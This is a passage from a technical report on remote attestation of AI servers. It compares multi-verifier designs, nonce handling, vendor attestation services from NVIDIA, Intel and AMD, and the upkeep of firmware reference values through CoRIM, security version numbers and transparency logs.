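3. Each component verifier appraises its share and returns a signed result.
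4. The lead verifier checks those signatures, applies its own policy and sends one aggregated result to the key service.

The lead verifier has to trust all three component verifiers. The draft also has each of them fully trust the lead verifier, which is more than the example needs. A GPU signs its own evidence, so NVIDIA's verifier can check it no matter who delivers it. A component verifier has to trust the lead verifier only when a part can't sign its own evidence and the lead verifier signs for it.

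In the **cascaded pattern**, the verifiers work in sequence, without a lead verifier. Intel first appraises the CPUs, then passes the whole package and its result to NVIDIA. NVIDIA appraises its own parts and passes everything to the builder, which appraises the BMC and combines the three results. The combined result returns through NVIDIA and Intel to the key service. Each verifier trusts its neighbours, and the key service has to trust all three. Three checks of half a second each take a second and a half in sequence, whereas in the hierarchical pattern they could run at the same time.

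The **hybrid pattern** combines the two. For example, Intel could pass the package to NVIDIA, which could then act as lead verifier for the builder and for separate verifiers of its own.

| Pattern | Compromised verifier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Lead | Approve an altered server, combine results wrongly, leak evidence about every part |
| Hierarchical | NVIDIA's | Give false verdicts on the parts it appraises and leak their evidence |
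| Cascaded | Any | Give false verdicts on its own parts, drop or delay evidence, alter unsigned results, leak evidence about every part |
| Hybrid | NVIDIA's, as lead for the rest | Do all of this, and misreport the verdicts of the verifiers behind it |

Signatures limit the damage a compromised verifier can do only if someone checks them. In the hierarchical pattern, component verifiers must sign their results, but the draft requires only the lead verifier to check the signatures. If the key service also received the signed originals and checked them, a compromised lead verifier could withhold NVIDIA's verdict but not forge one. In the cascade, the draft recommends signatures without requiring them. The draft is also unclear about who signs the combined result. One passage has it signed only after it returns to the first verifier, while another recommends that the verifier that produced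 a result sign it. If nobody signs before the result is sent back, NVIDIA's verifier could change the builder's verdict.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest that dividing appraisal among several verifiers can protect privacy, because no verifier needs to see all the evidence. The basic cascade instead reduces privacy, because three companies receive evidence about all 23 parts. To protect privacy, the server would have to encrypt each part's evidence for the verifier that appraises it.

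*Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture* (2024), an earlier IETF draft, proposed that the relying party collect and aggregate the results itself, without a combining verifier. This removes the most dangerous target in the hierarchical pattern, but the key service then needs every verifier's key and has to interpret the results as a set.

### Who judges the arrangement?

A verifier still has to check whether a server has seven GPUs instead of eight. In Richardson and colleagues' terms, this is a job for the "verifier le grand" rather than the "verifier le petit". Jun Zhang, a co-author of the draft on multiple verifiers, contributed both terms. They correspond roughly to that draft's lead verifier and component verifiers.

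The correspondence isn't exact. Deshpande and colleagues define the lead verifier by the messages it receives and forwards. It may apply its own policy and add claims, but it doesn't have to count the parts or check how they connect. A lead verifier that only gathered verdicts would approve the server with seven GPUs. It might also overlook the lead attester, which needs its own appraisal. Richardson and colleagues allow le petit to treat the lead attester as one more component.

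In the cascade, no verifier checks by default that all the expected parts are present. If a server should have eight GPUs but presents evidence for only seven, Intel could correctly approve the CPUs, NVIDIA the seven GPUs and the builder the BMC, and the combined result would contain no bad verdict. The builder could reasonably do this check because it knows what it installed, but the operator would have to tell it about every later replacement. In the hierarchical pattern, a tenant can keep the signed list of expected parts on its own lead verifier and leave firmware to the component verifiers.

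### Whose nonce?

If each part signed a nonce from its own verifier, every verifier could confirm that its share of the evidence was new. But without a shared nonce, the package would not show that all the parts had answered the same challenge.

Both drafts describe a single nonce. The lead verifier, or the first verifier in a cascade, checks freshness for the whole group. The other verifiers receive the nonce with the evidence and return it with their results, so the final result can be compared with the original challenge. The signature that Richardson and colleagues recommend adding to the nonce shows who chose it, but not when. A compromised lead verifier could therefore send NVIDIA last month's GPU evidence with last month's nonce and receive a new verdict on it. A tenant who doesn't trust the lead verifier could have the key service choose the nonce and check that NVIDIA's signed result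 contains it.

Richardson and colleagues also allow separate nonces when the server passes on results from other verifiers. The server must then prove that those results are recent, which it can do by signing each stored result together with a new nonce.

A **combined nonce**, which neither draft describes, would satisfy all three verifiers at once. The server would collect their nonces *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃, and every part would sign over

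*n* = Hash(*n*₁ ‖ *n*₂ ‖ *n*₃)

Each verifier would receive all three values, recompute *n* and check that its own nonce is among the inputs. The evidence could not be older than any of the three nonces. This would require an extra round of messages, and existing services would have to add the check.

### Who runs the working systems?

| System | Who runs it | What it appraises itself | What it gets from others |
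|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs and switches | Nothing from outside NVIDIA |
| Local GPU verifier | The customer | NVIDIA GPUs | Reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA |
| Trust Authority | Intel | Confidential guests on Intel CPUs | GPU verdicts from NVIDIA |
| Azure's attestation service | Microsoft | Confidential guests on Azure | Certificates from the CPU makers |
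| Trustee | Anyone who installs it | Evidence for which it has a backend | GPU verdicts from NVIDIA, if the owner sets it up that way |
| Veraison | Anyone who installs it | Evidence for which it has a plugin | Reference values and endorsements from suppliers |

NVIDIA's remote service opened in July 2023 for H100 GPUs and added support for several GPUs at once and for switches in 2024, according to the company's *Releases*. The service returns a signed overall result and a separate set of claims for each device. The releases listed up to August 2025 don't mention support for network cards, although NVIDIA publishes reference values for several of its own, so an operator would need another verifier for them.

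The local verifier makes the comparison on the customer's own machine, but it still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains.

Intel's Trust Authority comes closest to the hierarchical pattern, except that the lead verifier also appraises the CPU evidence. The service forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's response and places that response inside its own signed token. Each request can include up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026). At most, the result covers the example server's two CPUs and eight GPUs, leaving out the other 13 parts.

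The customer must also do much of the work of combining the results in the token. In Intel's sample, the GPUs' overall result is "true" while the CPU platform is "OutOfDate" with six security advisories, and no field gives a combined result. Intel's sample policies check every GPU in the token, but not how many there are. Intel also allows the GPU to be in a different server from the guest, so a composite token doesn't prove that both are on the same machine. The token includes each GPU's unique identifier, which a tenant can compare with the signed list of parts.

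Delegation makes Intel's service dependent on NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, not even for the CPU evidence it has already checked. If NVIDIA responds slowly, the nonce may expire before the response arrives. Intel offers a local GPU verifier to reduce this dependence, but that verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

Microsoft runs an attestation service for Azure, where a verifier has to check the virtual TPM's quote and log, the AMD or Intel report beneath them, and the link between the two. The result profile that engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposed can include GPU verdicts, but a tenant would still have to ask whether Microsoft appraised the GPU evidence or relayed NVIDIA's verdict. A tenant who uses Microsoft's service also relies on Microsoft both to host the machine and to appraise it.

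**Trustee and Veraison** are open source, so a tenant can run either one and control the policy. But NVIDIA describes a setup in which Trustee, part of the Confidential Containers project, sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service, so the tenant controls the lead verifier but not the GPU verdict. Veraison runs its plugins as separate processes, so a faulty plugin is better contained than in Trustee, which runs as a single process. The two projects maintain separate code for some of the same platforms, including AMD SEV-SNP.

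### Evidence that comes with its own verification code

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose a way for one verifier to handle many evidence formats without built-in code for any of them. In their system, TrustMee, the machine being appraised supplies the program that checks its evidence, or names one that the verifier can download. The program is a WebAssembly component, which is portable code that runs in a sandbox and can access only what the verifier makes available.

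1. The verifier receives the evidence, the component or its identifier, and any certificates it needs.
2. It computes a hash of the component and checks the component's signature, if it has one.
3. It runs the component in the sandbox, with a limit on computation. The component parses the evidence, checks the signatures and returns a set of claims.
4. The verifier compares the claims with reference values. Its policy also states which component hashes or signers it accepts.
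5. It signs a result that includes the component's hash and, where available, its signer's key.

If a verifier accepts verification code from the machine under examination, a malicious component could return perfect claims about an Intel guest that doesn't exist. To guard against this, the verifier selects the policy independently of the component, and the policy rejects claims from any component whose hash or signer isn't on its list. Unsigned components can still run, but they get a small computation budget and no network access.

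The researchers built TrustMee into Trustee and tested it on Intel and AMD evidence, with 50 runs per setting. TrustMee's AMD check took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's ordinary code. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, it took 1.47 times as long, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. TrustMee's Intel TDX check was 3.3% faster than Trustee's own, mainly because the researchers had replaced Intel's library with a quicker one. Ordinary code with the same quicker library was about three times as fast as TrustMee.

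A component also takes 0.27 to 0.51 seconds to compile the first time, and sending it with the evidence adds 3 to 4 megabytes. Neither would matter much to a tenant who checks a server once before releasing a key.

TrustMee's more important limits concern trust. An approved component with a mistake in it will still give wrong claims about its own platform. TrustMee also relies on its sandbox to contain the code it runs, and the sandbox's compiler has had two known flaws that could have let code escape. Finally, TrustMee doesn't settle who decides which signers deserve approval.

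TrustMee's largest gap for an AI server is that its tests didn't include a GPU, switch or network card. The tests did combine a check of a container's policy with a check of the CPU guest beneath it, which shows that verification components can work in layers. Someone would still have to write components for the server's other devices and one for their arrangement. NVIDIA would be the obvious author of the GPU component, so TrustMee would make NVIDIA's verification code visible but not independent of NVIDIA.

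### When the vendor judges its own chips

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and, when the remote service is used, issues the verdict. Intel also appraises guests on its own CPUs, but its customers have had more alternatives. When Intel's Trust Authority was new, Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues wrote for Intel and NVIDIA that a cloud provider, a software company or the customer could run the verifier for an Intel CPU, but they named only NVIDIA's service for GPUs.

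The conflict of interest is sharpest just after someone finds a flaw in firmware. If NVIDIA immediately withdraws the reference value for that firmware, GPUs running it start to fail appraisal and customers lose the use of their servers. If NVIDIA waits for a fix, its service keeps approving firmware that the company knows is weak. The evidence here does not show that NVIDIA has delayed a withdrawal for this reason, but its release notes describe a similar choice. Until December 2024, the remote service passed GPUs with pre-release drivers, even though the certificates for those drivers' reference values were on hold. NVIDIA then changed the service to fail such GPUs unless the customer asks to allow them. The new rule is better, but before the change, customers who looked only at the verdict were accepting pre-release software without choosing to.

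A second verifier could catch a lax policy, a break-in at the remote service, or a false verdict that a government orders for one particular customer, because none of these requires a change to the chip. The argument that customers have to trust NVIDIA anyway is therefore weaker for these lesser failures than for a deliberately rigged chip. A dishonest NVIDIA could build a GPU that signs false measurements, and an independent verifier would accept them.

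NVIDIA runs the remote service in an attested enclave, which in principle lets outsiders check what code issues the verdicts. An independent check would require a reference value for that code from someone other than NVIDIA. The service also collects each customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity, so NVIDIA can learn roughly where its GPUs are and when their owners check them.

Local verification solves part of this problem. The customer can inspect the verifier, apply a stricter policy and get a verdict when the remote service is down. But NVIDIA still decides which firmware counts as genuine and which certificates are valid, and the local verifier still sends requests to NVIDIA's servers. A site with no internet connection can't make those requests. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an option for such sites called Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the data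 on the customer's premises but is available only under an agreement with NVIDIA.

Where the local verifier runs also matters. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* calls the company's remote service the "most secure" option. There is a sound argument for that label, though it also suits NVIDIA's interests. If the local verifier runs inside the guest it is helping to appraise, an attacker who controls the guest can replace it with a program that always reports success. A tenant can avoid this by running the verifier on a separate machine, or by confirming from the CPU's quote that the guest loaded the genuine verifier.

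NVIDIA's terms may also make independent checking harder. NVIDIA forbids production use of the research version of its attestation services and requires written approval for any use of the output to develop competing products. A company might therefore need NVIDIA's permission to test a rival GPU verifier against NVIDIA's verdicts.

A tenant with valuable weights can still improve on the vendor's verdict by running its own lead verifier, comparing the GPUs' identities with the signed list, and refusing releases with known flaws even when NVIDIA approves them. These checks won't catch firmware flaws that only NVIDIA knows about, because a hash identifies a release but doesn't reveal its flaws.

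## What does it take to keep reference values current as firmware changes?

A verifier that has the right reference values today may not have them next week. The example server has five types of part. If the maker of each type issued four firmware releases a year, the verifier's owner would have to update the reference values 20 times a year, or about every 18 days. If the operator also took 20 days to install each release across its fleet, its servers would rarely all run the same firmware.

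### One update, from build to retirement

Suppose NVIDIA fixes a flaw in a GPU's VBIOS firmware.

1. NVIDIA builds the new release. The same build generates a reference integrity manifest, a file of expected measurements, as NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the service that distributes these files.
2. NVIDIA signs the manifest and publishes it.
3. The verifier's owner fetches the manifest, checks the signature and starts accepting the new release. The old release remains acceptable for now.
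4. The operator installs the new firmware on one server, confirms that the server passes, and then updates the others.
5. When the last server has the new release, the verifier's owner stops accepting the old one.
6. NVIDIA can withdraw the old manifest for all its customers by revoking the certificate behind the signature.

Between steps 3 and 5, the verifier accepts both the old and new reference values so that servers don't fail attestation during the rollout. Suppose an operator updates 1,000 servers evenly over 20 days. If the verifier switches to the new value on the first day, servers still waiting for the update fail, and if it switches on the last day, servers that already have the update fail. Either way, half the fleet fails on average, and the operator loses about 10,000 server-days. Accepting both releases avoids this loss, but for those 20 days an attacker can put the flawed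 release back on an updated server and the server will still pass.

If a server receives new firmware before the verifier receives the matching reference values, the error depends on how the verifier looks up those values. A verifier that stores a list of hashes for each GPU model finds a mismatch, which looks the same as tampering. NVIDIA's verifier uses the version in the GPU's report to choose a manifest, so a release without a manifest causes a failed lookup instead. For a failed lookup, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends checking the list of supported versions and avoiding any version that keeps failing. For a mismatch, it recommends resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and trying again, and no longer using the GPU if it fails a second time.

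A manifest can also be missing for hardware already on sale. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that the service had no manifest for one H200 VBIOS version. The buyer found a manifest for what seemed to be a newer version, but not for the one in the report. An owner of a GPU with the older version would have had to update the VBIOS before the GPU could pass attestation.

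Operators can't always go back to the previous firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that once a server used for confidential computing has firmware version 1.8.0 or later for HGX Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU board, it can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. An operator who installs 1.8.0 before the verifier accepts it has to update the verifier or leave the server failing attestation.

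The quickest way to resolve a measurement mismatch is to register a new expected hash, but this can defeat the purpose of the check. *Renew Attestation Policy After Measurement Mismatch*, a guide from the confidential-computing vendor enclaive, describes a script that does this after the administrator types "y". If the administrator copies the hash from the failing machine without comparing it with a value from the firmware's maker, the verifier will accept whatever the machine is running.

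### NVIDIA's reference-value service

NVIDIA opened its public manifest service in August 2023. A verifier can request the list of identifiers or fetch one manifest by its identifier. A page on the IETF wiki gives four examples from April 2025:

| Identifier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 | GPU firmware that comes with driver 535.104.05, for the GH100 chip in the H100 |
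| NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001 | VBIOS version 96.00.5E.00.01, for one variant of the board and chip |
| NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA | Firmware 28.39.4082 for one model of ConnectX-7 network card |
| NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001 | Firmware version 96.10.5E.00.01, for one variant of a switch |

A verifier needs one driver manifest and one VBIOS manifest to check an H100. The number of manifests grows with both board variants and releases. NVIDIA gives no total in its release notes, but a customer can count the identifiers in the service's list.

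The service uses two formats. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* says that driver and VBIOS manifests for all Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are SWID tags, an older XML format for identifying software. In the guide's sample, each measurement has a number, a SHA-384 hash, a flag showing whether it is active and a count of alternatives. The signature comes with four certificates.

The other format is CoRIM. According to the IETF wiki page, only the ConnectX-7 used it in April 2025. NVIDIA now lists the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as well. For the ConnectX cards, NVIDIA also publishes the manifests alongside the firmware, so an operator can collect both at once.

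The decoded ConnectX-7 manifest on the wiki page has five measurements: a layout version and four SHA-512 hashes. It has no expiry date and no security version number. Without a security version number, the verifier can't use the manifest to accept a range of releases, so the verifier's owner needs a new file for each one.

In the manifest, the statement that contains the hashes identifies the part only by its vendor, "NVIDIA". The product and firmware version appear only in the file's identifiers. Under CoRIM's matching rules, the statement would therefore apply to any NVIDIA part, including a GPU. A GPU wouldn't pass by accident, because its hashes would differ. But if a verifier counted reference values to tell whether any exist for a part, it would count these for a GPU that has none of its own, and report a mismatch instead of a missing value.

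### How NVIDIA retires a value

NVIDIA's instructions for checking signatures describe a three-level certificate chain for its CoRIM files, with an intermediate authority for each product. The certificate behind the ConnectX-7 manifest is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. The IETF wiki page describes it as the signing certificate for the product's manifests, not for one release. If NVIDIA revoked it to withdraw one flawed release, every other manifest that relies on it would also become invalid. To retire only one release, NVIDIA would have to remove that release's file from the service, and a verifier with a stored copy might not detect the removal.

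NVIDIA has finer control over GPU firmware. Its certificate-status service has covered driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023 and switch manifests since August 2024, according to the service's release notes. The compatibility matrix gives a manifest status for each supported combination, so NVIDIA can evidently put one release on hold without affecting the rest. A customer can override a hold in either NVIDIA's local verifier or the remote service, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a warning that then appears in the result.

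Stored copies weaken both methods. The manifest service sends no time limit for keeping a file, so each client has to choose its own. An offline site has the same problem with certificate status, since its local copy shows only what NVIDIA had revoked at the last update.

The verifier's software also needs updating. On August 5, 2025, NVIDIA changed how clients present their access keys to the manifest and certificate-status services, and nvTrust users needed version 2.6.2 or later to use the new method. NVIDIA announced that keys would become mandatory ten days later, and that requests without one would get slower service. An operator who missed either notice could have seen sound GPUs fail or time out even though their firmware had not changed.

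The server could instead supply its own reference values, signed by an authority the verifier trusts. Ott and colleagues propose such a scheme, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues object that it moves the upkeep from one verifier to many attesters. The verifier would still have to decide which authorities may sign and keep track of revocations.

### Twenty entries or 1,024

If the verifier accepts four firmware releases for each of the five types of part, it needs 5 × 4 = 20 entries when each type's releases are listed separately. If its owner instead lists whole-server combinations, and all parts of one type always run the same release, it needs 4⁵ = 1,024. Accepting a fifth GPU release adds one entry to the separate lists and 4⁴ = 256 to the list of combinations.

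The short list of 20 entries accepts all 1,024 combinations, although the makers may have tested only a few. NVIDIA publishes a compatibility matrix because some GPU, VBIOS and driver versions don't work together, or don't work in every mode. A sensible compromise is to keep the 20 entries and add a conditional endorsement for each tested set. With six tested sets, the owner would maintain 26 statements.

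As written, the CoRIM draft requires a separate statement for each accepted value of a TPM register in the ordinary case, where several releases are measured with the same algorithm. Birkholz and colleagues do allow one statement to list several acceptable hashes for each register and accept any combination of them, so five registers with four hashes each would fit in one statement with 20 hashes. But every hash in a register's list must use a different algorithm, so an author can't list four SHA-384 hashes for one register.

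### Why some measurements are hard to predict

A firmware maker can calculate the hash of its own code before release, but it can't know how each customer will set up a server. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* shows how many other things affect the measurements of a virtual machine:

- **Settings.** One TPM register, PCR 1, covers the boot order, boot entries and microcode updates. Changing the boot order changes the register even if all the code stays the same.
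- **Processor count.** AMD's launch measurement includes a hashed block for each virtual CPU. The same firmware therefore has a different expected value on a virtual machine with 8 virtual CPUs than on one with 16. Four firmware releases and six machine sizes make 24 values.
- **Memory size.** On Intel TDX, the first running hash, RTMR0, covers the data structure that describes the machine's memory to the firmware.
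- **Event order.** If five drivers can load in any order, the running hash can have 5! = 120 different final values.

A verifier can handle changes of order by reading the log of individual events. It recomputes the final hash from the log to confirm that nobody has edited it, then checks each event against a list of reference values. Five drivers that can load in any order then need five reference values instead of 120. The other changes require someone to calculate the value for each configuration. *Virtual Machine attestation on Arm CCA*, a conference talk by Brucker, presents a tool that does this for virtual machines on Arm's confidential-computing platform. The tool sometimes needs input from the software that creates the virtual machine, because that software decides the machine's layout.

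Repairs can change measurements too. Some Hopper GPUs have faulty memory channels that NVIDIA can permanently switch off by programming fuses on the chip, which saves the customer from returning the GPU. The GPU's measurements include these fuses. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that repaired GPUs could fail attestation with five listed driver releases, and told customers to upgrade to 550.127.05 or later. It attributes these failures to legitimate hardware changes and suggests showing the advisory to security teams to confirm the cause. But the advisory shows only that a repair could be the cause. To rule out tampering, the operator would have to check the repair record for that GPU, or upgrade the driver and see whether the GPU passes.

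Providers often publish or check only the values that don't change. Google leaves the hash of the complete firmware out of PCR 0, although the TPM specification for PC firmware calls for it. Google starts every new virtual machine with its latest firmware, so including the hash would cause failures after updates that the tenant didn't request and might not know about. PCR 0 still includes a firmware version number. On AMD and Intel machines, the CPU's launch measurement also covers the firmware. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes a signed endorsement that the tenant can compare with this measurement.

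Edgeless Systems, which makes software for running AI in confidential virtual machines, describes a similar choice in its 2024 documentation for Continuum. A customer can require measurements that the cloud provider controls and outsiders cannot reproduce, but a change by the provider will then block new machines from joining. By default, Continuum checks only stable values. This keeps the service running, but an attacker who changed something outside those values would go unnoticed. These accounts come from manuals and advisories, which explain how failures happen but not how often, so an operator planning a fleet would have to measure the failure rate on its own servers.

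### Intel's levels, AMD's numbers and server makers' registers

Intel groups updates into trusted computing base (TCB) levels instead of using a separate hash for every microcode release. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on, and a TCB level lists these components with a security version number (SVN) for each. The verifier compares the SVNs in a quote with the published levels for that CPU family and assigns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". An ordinary update that leaves the SVNs unchanged requires no new reference data.

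When Intel fixes a security flaw, it publishes a new TCB level and starts a process called TCB recovery. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* notes that all the parties involved must deploy the updates. Intel supplies the microcode, the server's maker may have to include it in a new BIOS release, and the operator must install that release and restart the server. The verifier must also fetch the new level, or it will keep approving servers that lack the fix.

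Intel offers "early" reference data and a "standard" version that follows 12 months later. A verifier that uses the early data reports unpatched servers as out of date almost immediately. One that uses the standard data gives operators a year to patch, but during that year a server with a publicly known flaw can still be reported as "UpToDate". Fortanix, a vendor of confidential-computing software, warns that an infrastructure provider could use this period to delay security updates without its customers noticing. A tenant can prevent this by requesting the early data or a specific numbered edition. Intel's Trust Authority also reports the date of the server's level and the relevant advisories (Intel), so a tenant could set a shorter grace period, such as 30 days.

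Verifier owners who rely on Intel's levels don't have to track microcode releases themselves, but a mistake by Intel affects every verifier that uses the data. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel admitted that Intel's early data had been "over-enforcing" upgrades. To get the best status, some servers had to load new microcode through the BIOS, although loading it from the operating system should have been enough. Operators who trusted the status may have scheduled BIOS updates they didn't need.

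A different error affected the recovery that Intel began in August 2025. Intel reported that its verification library could leave some advisories out of the results, although the overall status and date were correct. A tenant who accepts out-of-date servers only if all their advisories are on an approved list could have accepted a server with an unapproved advisory that the library omitted.

Intel's support for a processor also ends eventually. After the ordinary servicing period, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. Once all servicing has ended, the processor can no longer get a positive result after the next recovery in the early data, according to Intel's notice accompanying the data. The server may work as well as before, but a verifier with a strict policy will reject it, and no firmware update will help. Intel also cautions that even a supported platform with every fix may not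 get the best status, "UpToDate".

AMD leaves more of the decision to the verifier's owner, who sets the lowest acceptable version numbers for the firmware and microcode. After AMD announces a flaw, the owner has to find the corrected version numbers in AMD's security bulletin and raise the minimum. Since the signing key depends on the version numbers, the verifier also needs a new certificate for each chip after a security update, or 2,000 certificates for a fleet of 1,000 two-CPU servers.

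Reference values for a server's BIOS are harder still to keep current, because the server's TPM registers combine the maker's code with the operator's settings. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes values for each firmware release of the complete systems it builds, but only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. For the remaining registers, an operator can record values from a machine it believes to be sound. If somebody altered that machine before the recording, the operator will check the rest of the fleet against the altered values.

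Many BMCs offer no signed measurement to compare with reference values, so updating those values would make no difference. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, where an external root of trust guards the BMC, the evidence covers both stored copies of the BMC firmware. If an update replaces one copy before the other, the verifier will need reference values for the old and new releases at the same time, even for a single BMC.

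| Part | What the maker publishes | Work after an ordinary release | Work after a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | Hashes for each driver and VBIOS release | Accept the new manifest | Accept the new manifest, then reject the old one |
| Intel CPU | TCB levels for each CPU family | Usually none | Fetch the new level |
| AMD CPU | Security bulletins with corrected versions | Usually none | Raise the minimum and fetch new certificates |
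| Server BIOS | Values for some registers, if any | Fetch or record new values | Fetch or record new values, then remove the old ones |

### Exact hashes, minimum versions and trusted signers

If exact hashes are too much work to maintain, the verifier's owner can write a looser rule. A minimum-SVN rule accepts any release whose security version number is high enough, and a signer rule accepts anything signed with an approved key. Intel's older SGX technology, which protects individual programs, lets a verifier choose between an exact hash and a signer. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source developer conference, list the two SGX fields as MRENCLAVE for the program's image and MRSIGNER for the party that signed it.

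Suppose a GPU maker issues four releases in a year:

| Release | SVN | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | First release |
| 1.1 | 5 | Better performance |
| 1.2 | 6 | Fix for a security flaw in 1.0 and 1.1 |
| 1.3 | 6 | Support for a new board |

An owner using exact hashes has to approve each release and, after the fix, remove the flawed versions 1.0 and 1.1. An owner using a minimum SVN only has to raise it once, from 5 to 6. A signer rule needs no changes, but it still accepts 1.0 and 1.1.

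A minimum SVN can't separate releases 1.2 and 1.3, because both have SVN 6. If someone finds a new flaw in 1.3 that 1.2 doesn't have, an owner who checks hashes can remove the hash of 1.3 at once and move servers back to 1.2. With a minimum SVN, servers running 1.3 will pass until the maker issues a fixed release with SVN 7 and the owner installs it everywhere and then raises the minimum.

Both looser rules also depend on the device to check signatures properly before running firmware. If an attacker gets past that check, altered firmware may be able to report an SVN of 6. The Supermicro flaws that Binarly found were failures of this kind. A hash taken by an intact root of trust would still expose the altered code.

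| | Exact hash | Minimum SVN | Trusted signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after the four releases | Four additions, two removals | One increase | None |
| Old release with a known flaw | Fails once the owner removes it | Fails once the owner raises the minimum | Passes |
| New release the owner hasn't examined | Fails | Passes if its SVN is high enough | Passes |
| Altered firmware that evades the device's signature check | Fails | May pass | May pass |
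| Special build that the maker signs for one target | Fails unless the maker publishes its hash | Passes if its SVN is high enough | Passes |

Signer rules need maintenance too, because keys and certificates change. The certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 for Secure Boot, which stops a computer from starting unsigned boot code, began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026), machines with only the old certificates will still start but won't receive future certificates, revocations or updates to an early boot program. Owners of Linux confidential virtual machines on Azure with the old certificates have to recreate those machines.

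Replacing Secure Boot certificates can also break attestation. On Google's virtual machines, PCR 7 covers the Secure Boot keys and the lists of approved and forbidden boot software. Two system images signed with the same key give the same PCR 7 value, so a verifier can use that value to check the signer without tracking each release. But adding the new certificates, or adding a flawed program to the forbidden list, changes the value, and an owner who relies on PCR 7 then has to publish a new one.

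For the example server, a tenant has good reason to require exact hashes for GPU firmware and the guest's software, and to require Intel's early data for the platform beneath the guest. A minimum SVN is probably enough for a network card that handles only encrypted traffic. A rule that checks only the signer is hard to justify for any part that can read unencrypted weights.

### CoRIM's tools for change

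CoRIM can express more about firmware versions than NVIDIA's current files do. A supplier can publish a security version number (SVN) as an exact value or a minimum. Birkholz and colleagues define versions below the minimum as unsafe for normal use. A release with a lower SVN than another can still be safe, so the supplier has to decide where to set the minimum.

A **version series** lets a supplier attach different claims to different releases. For example, version 1.0 might receive a claim naming a known vulnerability, and version 2.0 a claim that it has none. The verifier tries the most precise condition first and stops at the first match. The operator can then respond to 1.0 with a warning and schedule an update, whereas withdrawing its reference value would make every server running it fail appraisal at once. Support for a series is optional, though, so a verifier might accept 1.0 without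 adding the claim about its vulnerability.

**Corrections** fix mistakes in the manifest itself. Each set of statements, called a tag, has an identifier and can have a version number. If a supplier left out a hash, it can issue version 1 of the tag to correct version 0 without implying that the firmware has changed. A new tag can also declare that it replaces an older one. The verifier must then disregard the old information, but it can do so only if it receives the new tag.

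**Validity periods** limit the harm if someone withholds a replacement manifest. During this period, the signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status. Expiry doesn't mean the firmware has become unsafe. With a 30-day period, a verifier cut off from the supplier could use a withdrawn value for at most 30 days. But the suppliers of 20 entries would have to sign about 240 renewals a year, and a missed renewal would cause sound servers to fail appraisal.

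A **tag list** activates many values at once. If the owner's policy requires tag lists, the verifier ignores a tag until a list activates it. A server builder that tests a new GPU release with a new switch release can put both suppliers' tags on one list, and the verifier must activate both or neither. This prevents a partial update to the verifier's records, where the new GPU firmware would pass but the matching switch firmware would fail.

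All-or-nothing activation also makes suppliers depend on each other. If one of five suppliers is late with its file, the verifier rejects the entire list, including an urgent fix from one of the other four. Every tag list must have an end date, so if the previous list expires while the owner waits for the missing file, the verifier may have no active values. An owner can reduce this risk by putting each urgent fix in a separate list.

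Activating the new reference values for GPU and switch firmware at the same time doesn't ensure that a server runs both new releases. While an operator is updating its fleet, the policy accepts the old and new releases of each. A server with new GPU firmware and old switch firmware would pass, although the builder tested only the two old releases together and the two new releases together. To exclude mixed servers, the policy must also require an endorsement for a tested combination.

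With each of these tools, the owner still has to make decisions about timing, such as how long two releases should overlap and what to do when a list is incomplete. Fioccola reviewed the draft for the IETF's operations specialists in January 2026 and called the concerns minor overall, but listed the missing guidance on deployment and compatibility under "Major Issues".

NVIDIA's manifests show why format compatibility matters. They follow revision 6 of the CoRIM draft and still contain two outer labels that revision 7 removed. The IETF wiki's procedure for reading the ConnectX-7 manifest includes stripping both labels before opening the file with a CoRIM tool. A verifier that followed the latest revision exactly might reject every such file, and the operator would then see a missing reference value for a card with ordinary firmware.

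### Who checks the new release?

A maker's reference value shows that the maker approved a release, but not that anyone else has examined it. If a maker published a reference value for a harmful build and sent the build to one customer, that customer's server would pass appraisal even under an exact-hash rule.

A **firmware transparency log** would make it easier to discover a special build signed for one customer. The log is a public list, and the maker can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The verifier accepts a hash only with proof that it is on the list. The maker could still sign a special build, but it would have to leave a public record. Although the log doesn't reveal what the firmware does, researchers could ask why no other customer had received that release.

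**Reproducible builds** let independent engineers compile a firmware's public source code with the same tools and settings and check that they get the same hash. If they do, they know which source code the hash represents and can look for flaws in it. Outsiders can't do this for the closed firmware on NVIDIA's GPUs.

Closed-source firmware needs a reviewer who can see the source code. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, has a programme for this called S.A.F.E. Approved security firms examine a maker's firmware and issue a signed report that identifies the reviewed release by its hash. A verifier could use this report much like the testing lab's certificate in the worked appraisal.

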